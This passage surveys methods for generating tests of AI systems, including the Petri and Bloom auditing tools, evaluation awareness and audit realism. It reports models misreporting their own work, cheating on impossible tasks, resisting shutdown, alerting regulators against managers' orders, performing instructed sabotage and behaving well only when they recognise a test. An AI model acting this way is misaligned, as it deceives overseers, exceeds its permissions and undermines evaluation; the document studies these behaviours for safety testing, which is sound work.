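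Newer models and longer rules have not eliminated disagreement. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified real conversations under a detailed written "constitution". They still disagreed 191 times, often about cases that the definitions did not settle, such as role-play aimed at a real person. In 93% of the disagreements between Opus and the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, Nano flagged a conversation that Opus did not, typically because Nano matched a harmful word and ignored the exceptions. A tester who compares a strong model with a weak one may therefore learn more about the weak model than about the rules.

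### Errors that every system shares

If both versions of the booking assistant falsely confirm a seat after a timeout, differential testing gives the generator no reward for finding it. Zhang and colleagues report a case of this kind. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges found that this broke the Model Spec's rule about presenting any point of view, but a search for disagreement would have passed over it. (Whether the refusal is a fault is debatable, since the document also asks for factual accuracy.)

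Models often share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so searching for disagreement may miss a larger share of errors as models improve.

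A larger panel does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to hard science questions, all generated by GPT-4.1, which newer models have since surpassed. When at least 80% of the answers in a set agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

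Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much two models' agreement can hide. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, they will both accept the same 0.5% of false claims. If the first model also makes every error the second makes, that overlap rises to 5%, even though neither model has become less accurate.

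Calculating this requires the right answers, but a consistency check can reveal part of it without them. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose they share an error on 10 of 100 pairs of claims, and in 6 of those 10 they accept both claims. The tester can prove those 6 errors. In the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the tester can't distinguish from both being right. In experiments on 15 open models, after a correction for their tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their replies.

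Choosing models from different families made little difference. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families than within them.

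### Deciding which differences matter

These criteria also reward differences that are not errors. If one booking assistant suggests the 9:40 flight and another a cheaper one at 11:15, both may serve the customer well. *CornerCase* (2026), which tests implementations of network protocols, finds many disagreements in which several behaviours are arguably acceptable, and uses a language model to rank the results for human review.

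*Doc2CI* (2026) examined 86 cases in which some models scored well and others badly at writing configuration files from the same description. In 51 of them, the reference answer was a short fragment and the low-scoring models had written a complete file around it, often a valid one. Only 18 involved broken output. The models were scored against a reference rather than compared with each other, but a search for disagreement would have flagged many of the same harmless cases.

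Even a real gap in a specification may not need closing. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) points out that authors sometimes leave wording loose on purpose, so a person must decide whether to tighten it or record that it is open. OpenAI treats its own specification as a living document that changes as new cases come to light (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026).

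These methods therefore still need a partial specification. The tester does not have to know the right answer to each input, but must say which differences count. In differential testing, the function *c* defines those differences. The tester who had *c* record whether a reply confirms a seat based that choice on the assistant's one rule. If *c* recorded the quoted price instead, the same generator would look for different conversations and could miss every false confirmation.

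In metamorphic testing, a relation specifies how the output should change, if at all, when the input changes, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. Changing a passenger's surname should not alter the fare, but changing the passenger's age from 30 to 1 probably should. Whether "I desperately need a seat" should be treated the same as "I need a seat" depends on whether the airline wants its assistant to try harder for anxious customers. Cho and colleagues found that the right relation varies even between simple tasks. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings should not change the answer, while replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may justifiably raise the review's score.

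Such a partial specification is often much easier to write than a full one. A tester can state that rewording a request should not change whether a booking succeeds, and apply this to a million conversations without working out the correct reply to any of them. However, testing this relation does not reveal an error if the assistant gives the same wrong reply to every wording.

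## Generating tests from a written description of a behaviour

A tester can also describe a fault in ordinary language, such as "the assistant says it has made a booking when it has not", and use a language model to generate situations where the fault could occur. This requires no training or numerical reward. The description is the selection criterion, so if the generator interprets it more narrowly than the tester meant, the tests will be narrower too.

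### Model-written evaluations

Perez and a team at Anthropic published a large early collection of such tests in December 2022. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 study, examined the part on risks from advanced AI, which has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories. For each category, such as seeking power, Perez's team wrote a description and some example questions. An early version of Claude then wrote new questions one at a time, each with two possible answers. In a separate step, a model decided which answer showed the behaviour, and paid workers spot-checked the results. One question is about whether the AI will ever check its own code without human review, and the answer in favour of this counts as power-seeking.

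People have tended to rate model-written questions highly. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) used a model to write questions about decisions such as raising a credit limit, and 405 ratings of them averaged 4.76 out of 5. The raters judged whether a question was sensible, well written and free of formatting errors, so a high rating doesn't show that the question measures what it was meant to measure.

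The 2024 study found signs of this in the Anthropic collection, where people had written roughly a third of the questions and models the rest. In the power-seeking category, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Neither set is an obvious standard for judging the other, because both had faults such as missing answer choices and wrong answer keys, and a model that graded the questions slightly preferred the model-written ones.

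The researchers then had a newer model write fresh questions. The average gap between the two sources fell from 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku to 2 or 3, but only after the researchers gave the generator topics taken from the human-written questions. Apparently the people and the first generator had thought of different situations when they read the same descriptions.

These questions also measure only what a model says it would do. A model that turns down power in a multiple-choice test might still take it while carrying out a task.

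### Petri

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, puts the target in a simulated situation where it can act. A person writes a seed instruction, and an auditor builds the rest of the test around it. For the booking assistant, the seed instruction might be to set the target up as a travel agent, play a customer who wants the 9:40 flight to Madrid, make the reservation system time out, and see what the target tells the customer. The audit then runs as follows:

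1. The auditor makes a plan and writes the target's system prompt, which contains its standing instructions.
2. It invents tools for the target, such as a flight search and a booking function.
3. It writes the customer's messages. Whenever the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result.
4. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another.
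5. The auditor ends the conversation, and a judge scores the transcript.

The first version of Petri also let the auditor write the opening words of the target's reply, a technique called prefilling. According to the current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, prefilling is now off by default because many leading models no longer allow it.

The judge scores every transcript on many dimensions, so a test about bookings can also reveal flattery. The current version has 38 dimensions, each scored from 1 to 10 with a written justification that cites particular messages. One dimension records admirable behaviour, and another records whether the target seemed to detect that it was being tested.

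For the first demonstration, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, covering deception, flattery, resistance to being shut down, cooperation with harmful requests and other behaviours. On an overall score for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score at about 0.15, slightly better than GPT-5, while the worst models scored above 0.4. Anthropic called the results "very provisional". Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was in a test, which complicated the comparison, and 111 scenarios are too few to explore many unusual cases.

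The size of these scores means little by itself. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the scores depend on how many seed instructions give the target a chance to show the behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. Suppose only 5 of the 111 seed instructions involve a tool that can fail. An assistant that lied about every failed tool call but was otherwise honest would be dishonest in less than 5% of its transcripts. Comparing two models on the same seed instructions is more informative.

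Individual transcripts can be useful whatever the averages are. In several, the target discovered wrongdoing at a fictional company and tried to report it to outsiders without being told to. Anthropic's researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the company's leaders were not involved, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. Some still tried to report a company for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggests that these models may be following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm.

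When writing seed instructions, Anthropic's team spends most of its time on ideas, which it takes from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. It then tries rough drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, and drops drafts that are unclear or redundant. Afterwards, people read the transcripts and revise any instructions the auditor misunderstood. Petri 2.0 added 70 seed instructions and measures to make the tests more realistic.

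*AlphaPetri* argues that hand-written seed instructions take a lot of work to produce and are limited by what their writers already expect to find. It replaces the writers with a search that favours whatever has improved results so far. This removes a bottleneck but brings back a numerical reward, which creates pressure toward false alarms and repetition.

*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic transferred development of Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. Anthropic wanted people to see Petri's results as neutral, an understandable concern given that the tool had ranked Anthropic's own model first. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. Other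 researchers used it in an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

### Bloom

In December 2025, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues at Anthropic released a companion tool that also writes the scenarios. In *Bloom* (2025), the tester supplies a "seed", which here means a configuration file for a whole set of tests rather than an instruction for a single test. The file contains a description of one behaviour and, if the tester has any, example transcripts. It also sets which models to use, how many scenarios to write, how long the conversations may be and how much the scenarios should differ.

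Suppose a tester gives Bloom the description "the assistant tells a customer that it has made a booking when the reservation system has recorded none" and asks for 50 scenarios. Bloom then goes through four stages.

In the understanding stage, a model reads the description and writes a longer account of the behaviour, including how it might appear and why it matters. For the booking assistant, the account might list an outright confirmation, an invented reference number and a promise that the receipt is on its way. The later stages all work from this account, so if it omits implied confirmations such as "You're all set for Friday", the scenarios may never elicit them.

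In the ideation stage, a model writes the scenarios. Each describes the situation, the simulated customer, the target's system prompt, the tools and an example of how the fault might appear. In one, the system times out while a customer is hurrying to the airport. In another, the payment goes through but the reservation fails. The diversity setting fixes the share of scenarios that are distinct. For a total of 50 scenarios at a setting of 0.2, Bloom writes ten distinct ones and makes four slightly altered copies of each. The copies help show whether small changes affect the assistant's behaviour, but the set covers fewer situations than 50 distinct scenarios would.

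During rollout, an auditor plays the customer and simulates the reservation system, adapting to what the assistant does. The conversation ends when the assistant shows the behaviour or the turns run out.

**Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. An honest report of the timeout might score 1, the reply "I've put your request through" might score 5, and a confirmation with an invented reference number might score 10. The elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that score at least 7, so the rate is 24% if 12 of the 50 transcripts do. A second model, the meta-judge, then writes a report on the whole set.

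An assistant that always gave a vague assurance worth 6 points would have an elicitation rate of zero, the same as one that was always honest, because both would score below the threshold. Bloom can also report the average score, which would distinguish them.

Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom is less suitable for checking whether a task was completed. In the booking example, there is no database to inspect, only results the auditor made up. The judge can compare the assistant's reply with a simulated timeout in the transcript, which is enough for this rule as long as the auditor's simulated results are consistent. If the auditor simulates a timeout and two turns later has the system find a reservation, nobody can tell whether the booking exists.

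Anthropic published results for four behaviours on 16 models, and says the tests took only a few days to design and produce. The researchers generated three sets of 100 scenarios for every model and behaviour. According to Anthropic, the elicitation rate for self-preservation was 87% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

The short names of the behaviours can mislead. In the tests for "instructed long-horizon sabotage", the target's system prompt includes a harmful secondary task and an instruction to avoid detection. A high rate therefore means that the target can carry out sabotage when told to, but it is weak evidence of whether the target would do so unprompted.

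*Petri Bloom*, the current version from Meridian Labs, runs on Petri's auditor and replaces the diversity setting with named variations. A tester might ask for five scenarios plus two variations of each, one with a trivial change and one with an upset customer, for 15 tests in total. A model now also writes the judge's scoring guide from the description. This saves work, but one misreading can affect both the scenarios and the scores. If the model interprets the description as covering only explicit confirmations, it may write no scenarios that invite a hint, and the judge may pass any hint that occurs anyway.

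The documentation therefore encourages people to review each stage's output before starting the next. They can edit the account of the behaviour, delete unrealistic scenarios, add their own and adjust the scoring guide.

### Exploration and measurement

Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure it.

| | Petri | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the scenarios | People write a seed instruction for each | A model writes them from one description |
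| Auditor's freedom | Can go back and try another approach | Carries on from where it is, by default |
| Judge's task | Score many behaviours | Score one behaviour and the quality of the test |
| Main result | Transcripts for people to read | An elicitation rate |

The two tools also select differently. With Petri, the auditor pursues whatever the seed instruction describes, and people then use the judge's scores to find the most worrying transcripts. The verdict *V* therefore affects which results anyone reads. This suits exploration, where one striking transcript can be more useful than a hundred dull ones, but the transcripts people read are not a representative sample.

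Bloom includes scenarios that fit the description and, at high diversity settings, differ from one another. It includes them whether or not the target fails, so the tester can calculate a failure rate. That rate applies to scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour, not to ordinary customers' requests.

Bloom normally writes new scenarios on every run, which complicates comparisons, but a tester can generate one set and reuse it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), the researchers asked Petri Bloom for 40 scenarios about self-preservation and used the 36 valid ones for every model they compared. The auditor still adapts to each target, so the conversations differ even when the scenarios are the same.

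Generating tests from a description works less well when failures are rare. *BLOOM-WILT* points out that auditors like Bloom's have no optimisation pressure, meaning that nothing pushes them toward inputs that have come closer to a failure. If the booking assistant lies in one scenario in 1,000, a set of 100 has only about a 10% chance of catching it. A generator trained on failures would probably do better here, but such training tends to narrow the range of tests.

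### How the generator reads the description

Gupta and colleagues tested how much it matters which model writes the scenarios. They gave four models OpenAI's definition of political bias and had each write 100 questions that might reveal it. Another model then sorted the questions by topic, type and political slant, with slant rated on a five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly Democratic. The researchers ran each configuration three times.

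| Scenario-writer | Favoured type of question | Political slant |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Requests for an opinion | The baseline for comparison |
| Grok 4 | Requests for an opinion | Many more strongly Democratic questions than the others |
| Kimi K2 | Policy | Many more strongly conservative questions |
| GPT-5 | Policy | Almost all neutral |

All four models spread their questions fairly evenly over the topics, although none wrote many about culture. A tester who checked only the list of topics would therefore have missed the difference.

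Adding two example questions, one from each side of politics, made Claude's questions more charged in both directions. When the researchers let it search the web and pointed it to the two main American parties' sites, it wrote mostly neutral questions about policy. The report's main text says that reasoning effort made no meaningful difference, but its appendix says that turning reasoning off produced an almost perfect political balance.

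A model assigned the political labels, and the report describes no human check of them, so the finer differences are uncertain. The contrast between GPT-5's neutral questions and Grok's charged ones is harder to dismiss, and it could easily change the verdict on a target. Suppose a target gives slanted answers to 30% of charged questions and 2% of neutral ones. Its answers will be slanted in about 5% of tests if 10% of the questions are charged, and in about 22% if 70% are.

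All four models may also share an assumption, for example about the user's country. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) extends Bloom so that the tester can specify that country. The tests for political bias dealt with the American divide between conservatives and progressives when no country was specified, and with religion and colonial history when the country was non-Western. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.8 out of 10 for political bias with no country specified and averaged 2.7 across twelve countries. The country also affected how the judge scored the answers, so the change of subject may not explain the whole drop.

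A fuller description can make an auditor more effective. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test whether coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks. They gave the auditor the abstract of a related benchmark and transcripts of the target attempting it, and cheating scores rose for every pair of auditor and target. The abstract alone produced most of the increase. Slater and colleagues think it gave the auditor a clearer idea of the behaviour and how to provoke it. But in a differently framed version of the test, the transcripts had no such effect.

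One response is to have the generator write down how it interprets the description, so that people can correct it. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool that does this. A model turns the tester's description into a list of observable patterns, marks each as acceptable or not, and records the alternatives it rejected. People edit this list before any test runs. For a study of deception in conversation, the researchers settled on ten criteria. Six cover what a target should not do, and four cover what it should do when the occasion arises, such as admitting uncertainty. They merged invented evidence and distorted evidence into one criterion because a transcript seldom shows which of the two occurred.

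The researchers also decided for themselves what the tests would cover. They paired each of the six forbidden behaviours with each of four kinds of situation, such as a user who relies on the answer or who starts from a false premise, and had a model write five scenarios for each of the 24 combinations. This kept the model from leaving out a whole kind of situation, though it could still slant the wording of a scenario.

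Even an explicit rule needs checking against each case it is applied to. The judge in ASSERT sets aside any criterion that the target had no chance to meet or break in the conversation. Fogliato and colleagues give the example of a criterion about false claims of tool use, which would not apply if the target never used a tool. For the booking assistant, this would excuse one of the worst failures, telling the customer that the seat is confirmed without ever contacting the reservation system.

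## Making generated tests resemble ordinary use

Scenarios that a model writes to bring out a fault may look nothing like the target's conversations with real customers. The target's behaviour in such a scenario, good or bad, might not carry over to ordinary use. Testers say these scenarios lack realism, but the word has three meanings.

A test can resemble deployment (the target's ordinary use) in three ways. It is *probable* if similar conversations often happen in deployment, *plausible* if a person reading it would find it believable, and *indistinguishable* if the target cannot tell it from deployment. A request to book seats for a circus troupe during an airport strike is plausible but improbable. A request for a seat to Madrid is both probable and plausible, but the target may recognise it as a test if the simulated reservation system returns tidier data than a real one would.

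Knowing how likely a test case is to occur in ordinary use helps a developer decide which faults to repair first. People can judge the results of plausible tests more easily because they can see at once what is happening. The target's ability to distinguish a test from deployment matters only if it might behave differently in the two, which was hardly a concern for most of the history of software testing.

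### The most probable path to a failure

Almost any self-driving car will crash if the simulator can make an oncoming car swerve into its lane at the last moment. A generator rewarded only for crashes could produce many such cases, and engineers would learn little from them. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) instead searches for the most probable path to a failure.

Their simulator moves forward in steps. At each step the generator chooses a chance event *x*, such as a gust of wind or another driver's turn, and a probability model gives the chance *p*(*x* | *s*) of that event in the current situation *s*. The generator tries to make the product of these probabilities as large as possible, on condition that the path ends in a failure. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum, so the reward uses logarithms:

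- log *p*(*x* | *s*) at each step before the end
- *B*, a fixed bonus of zero or more, if the path ends in a failure
- −*d* if the path ends without a failure, where *d* measures how far the system was from failing

Suppose a tester has estimated how often various events happen to the booking assistant and sets *B* to 0.

| Path | Probability | Log of the probability | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
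| The system times out and the customer asks whether the booking worked; the assistant falsely confirms | 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004 | −7.8 | 0 | −7.8 |
| The card is declined, the customer changes the passenger's name and then poses as an airline engineer; the assistant falsely confirms | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001 | −16.1 | 0 | −16.1 |
| An ordinary booking succeeds | 0.9 | −0.1 | −50 | −50.1 |

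The search selects the timeout, the more probable of the two failures. It selects a failure only if the penalty for not failing is large enough. If *d* were 5 for the ordinary booking, its total would be −5.1, and the search would select that conversation even though it contains no failure.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They searched for the most likely ways for aircraft to come dangerously close and reported the results to the developers. A variant extends differential testing to take likelihood into account, searching for likely paths on which a new system fails and an older one does not.

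The reward does not depend on how bad a failure is, so a scrape and a fatal crash earn the same bonus. Once the generator has found either one, it works only on making the path to that failure more probable. The method also depends on the probability model. Engineers can estimate winds and flight paths from data or expert knowledge, but estimating how probable a customer's next message is is much harder. The KL penalty described earlier is a rough substitute, since it also penalizes improbable inputs. However, it uses the probability that a language model would write the message, and customers may write quite differently.

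### When the target recognises a test

Unlike a collision-warning system in a simulator, a language model may recognize that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. The model might then behave better than it would in deployment, which makes it look safer than it is. It might also behave worse because it has concluded that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

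Researchers can measure awareness by searching the model's reasoning and replies for remarks about being in a test. This gives a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes how researchers study this silent recognition using a model trained to add type hints (notes on the kind of data that code handles) during evaluations but not in deployment. If the hints appear and the reasoning contains no mention of a test, the model has probably recognised one without saying so.

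Another way is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) treat the result as an upper bound on how well a model recognizes tests unprompted, since a model that cannot tell when asked is unlikely to notice on its own. They gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and measured the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

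These scores depend partly on which models wrote the real transcripts. Every judge found transcripts written by Claude models more like deployment than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so a different mixture can change the models' ranking. The upper bound also assumes that models answer honestly, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out that nobody has tested this assumption.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress remarks about being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to take misaligned actions when the scenario tempted it to. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues changed how often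 a model acted covertly by adding or removing remarks about testing in its reasoning, while Knecht and colleagues found that similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open models. The remarks may matter less than the recognition behind them, which can remain after the remarks are removed.

Nayan and colleagues found in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) that a model's ability to spot tests does not predict whether it will behave differently as a result, or how well it can control its awareness. A high detection score therefore doesn't prove that a model's other test results are misleading, but doubt about those results can be enough to make a test less useful. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned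 being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a target may recognise that it is being tested. Awareness is *task-driven* if the situation itself is unusual, for example because it offers an opportunity to sabotage safety research. It is *environment-driven* if the simulation is poor, for example because a tool returns an obviously fake result.

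The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt Petri's simulated environment to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had the auditor recreate ordinary tasks from coding sessions by the institute's staff. Most models did worse than chance at telling the recreations from the real sessions, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the researchers kept the same environment but added an opportunity for sabotage, the models could again pick out the tests.

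Souly and colleagues suggest that task-driven awareness may be unavoidable, because many of the worst risks arise in situations where nobody yet uses these models. They also argue that this awareness does less harm to a test if the same tasks occur in deployment, since the model would be just as suspicious there. This holds only if the tasks occur there at a similar rate.

In Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, Anthropic tried to remove the signs of testing that came from the environment while keeping the unusual situations the tests need. It added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and sends it back for a rewrite if it is too implausible. People also revised the seed instructions. They added concrete background so the auditor had less to invent, varied the names and places, and cut phrases that drew attention to a lack of oversight.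 They also moved the opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation and made them less obvious.

Anthropic tested both measures on ten models. On Claude models, the median relative drop in stated awareness was 21.7% with the new seed instructions alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 47.3% with both. A relative drop of 47.3% would still leave a rate of 30% at about 16%. The researchers had also revised the tests by hand to reduce stated awareness, and they say they have no concrete evidence of how the measures affect awareness that models do not mention.

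For most targets, misaligned behaviour stayed about as common as before, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed the subtler opportunities, which likely explains the decrease. If the booking assistant's timeout message is in the middle of a long list of routine results, the assistant may confirm the seat because it overlooked the message, or may never reach the point where it would have a reason to give a false confirmation. Neither outcome is much evidence about its honesty.

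### Comparing tests with real conversations

Counting a model's remarks about testing misses cases where it recognizes a test without saying so, and asking it whether a single transcript is a test produces many false alarms. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes highly confident that real conversations were tests. They preferred to show a judge one test transcript and one real transcript and ask which was real. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test as the real one. If the judge could not tell them apart, the rate would be 50%.

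Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In scenarios where a coding agent had to fix a bug but one check was impossible to pass, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the judge flagged the test as "too clean" much less often. Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly in the more realistic version, which suggests that the less realistic tests had not been badly misleading about cheating by this model.

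The library helped much less when the task itself was suspicious. In one scenario, the target learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The win rate was close to zero with the library alone, 15.0% with only a rewritten seed instruction, and 19.3% with both.

Real conversations can also look like tests. In comparisons between real transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as less realistic. A generator guided by this model's judgments of realism would therefore produce fewer harmful requests, even though real users make them.

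### Critique refinement

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, use the target's own sense of realism to improve each step of an audit. They call the method critique refinement. Whenever the auditor has to send a message or make up a tool result, the program does the following:

1. The auditor writes a first version.
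2. A copy of the target reads the conversation so far and this version, and explains what would make it look more like deployment.
3. The auditor revises its version.
4. Another copy of the target compares the old and new versions and picks the one that looks more like deployment.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 with the winner.

In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of criticism and then competed in a knockout tournament. The target saw only the winner. The researchers used 149 of Petri 2.0's seed instructions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, and limited each audit to 30 turns with no backtracking.

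| Target | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Stated awareness also fell, though GPT-5.5 had shown very little to begin with. These are large relative gains, but Opus 4.8 still picked out the real transcript 93% of the time, so a model could still recognize tests and behave well only during them.

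Criticism accounts for most of the improvement. When the auditor wrote several versions and the target chose among them, realism hardly improved. Sixteen rounds of criticism of a single version raised the win rate on Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 34%. The researchers think each round can remove a specific giveaway, whereas a new version may well contain the same giveaways.

### Running the target in its usual software

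Their second technique, DISH, changes the target's surroundings. Coding agents normally run inside a *harness*, the software that gives the model its standing instructions and tools. DISH runs the target in the real harness, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models or Codex CLI for OpenAI's, and intercepts the traffic so the auditor can still control what the target sees.

On 24 seed instructions for coding agents, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% on Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% on GPT-5.5. The gains on three other models were not statistically significant, and stated awareness hardly changed. Adding four rounds of critique refinement gave the highest win rate on every target, including 9% on GPT-5.5.

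Most of these scenarios involve high stakes, so the task itself may reveal that it is a test, however good the harness is. To remove this cause, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and compared each result with the original session. The better of the two techniques still stayed below 20% on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. This is much worse than the result Souly and colleagues got with older models, and it means the simulated surroundings still contain many signs of a test.

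The experiment also revealed a flaw in the measure, which can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. With Opus 4.7 as the target, judges preferred DISH to ordinary Petri in 59% of direct comparisons, on average. But when each was compared with real sessions, judges preferred ordinary Petri slightly more often, 15.8% of the time compared with 13.6% for DISH. The same reversal occurred within individual tasks. Realism may not be a single scale, because one transcript may have more convincing tool results and another a more convincing user.

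### Realism against elicitation

A more realistic test may no longer test what its author intended, since an auditor can always make a conversation more ordinary by leaving out the temptation the model was supposed to face. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a judge score, from 0 to 1, how faithfully each audit carried out its seed instruction. On Sonnet 4.6, the 16 rounds of criticism that greatly improved realism also lowered this score from 0.89 to 0.79. On GPT-5.5, the main setting lowered it from 0.88 to 0.73.

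The researchers traced the larger drop in faithfulness to GPT-5.5's critiques. On the ten seed instructions with the worst losses, they replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, and faithfulness recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. Opus 4.8 referred to the test's specific aim in 49% of its critiques, compared with about 9% for GPT-5.5. The gains in realism remained when the researchers left out the audits that had strayed, so straying cannot explain most of the improvement.

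The refined audits also revealed different faults. These audits were longer, put less pressure on the target and built up to the harmful element more slowly. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for the two Claude models and Gemini but fell for GPT-5.5.

One scenario made the target a shopping assistant on an illegal drug market. In the ordinary version, this was explicit in the system prompt, and Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the refined version, the system prompt resembled that of any online shop, and Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers and ranked them, then stopped itself a turn later. Opus 4.8 more often misreported its own work. It told a director that a notice had gone to two people when it had no email tool and had only written a file. The booking assistant had the same fault, but the ordinary audits were too short and had too few tools to reveal it.

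GPT-5.5's improvement is harder to interpret because its refined audit presented an easier situation. In one ordinary audit, it monitored a power station, found falsified emissions figures and alerted the regulator against its managers' orders. In the refined version, no emissions limit had been broken and GPT-5.5 could reach a manager, so it raised the matter internally. The refined audit of Sonnet 4.6 built up to a crisis, and Sonnet 4.6 alerted the regulator. It is unknown how GPT-5.5 would have responded to that crisis.

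Some of the increase in concerning behaviour may come from the scoring rules. Petri's judge gives at most 4 out of 10 to anything a target does after indicating that it knows its actions are not real. If a better simulation keeps the target from indicating this, the same behaviour can score higher.

Critique refinement uses a lot of computing power, which could be used for more attempts instead. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore let an ordinary auditor work for 235 turns, going back and trying new approaches, with roughly the same amount of computing power. For each seed instruction, they selected the most concerning attempt and the most realistic one. The most concerning attempts scored higher for misaligned behaviour than the refined audits on all three targets, but they were much less realistic.

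Choosing the most realistic attempts did not close the gap. On Sonnet 4.6, these attempts reached 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement and 9% for a single ordinary audit. On Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, they were hardly better than a single ordinary audit. To avoid rewarding luck, the researchers chose each attempt using half of the real transcripts and scored it using the other half. Using the same transcripts for both would have raised the Sonnet 4.6 figure to 26%.

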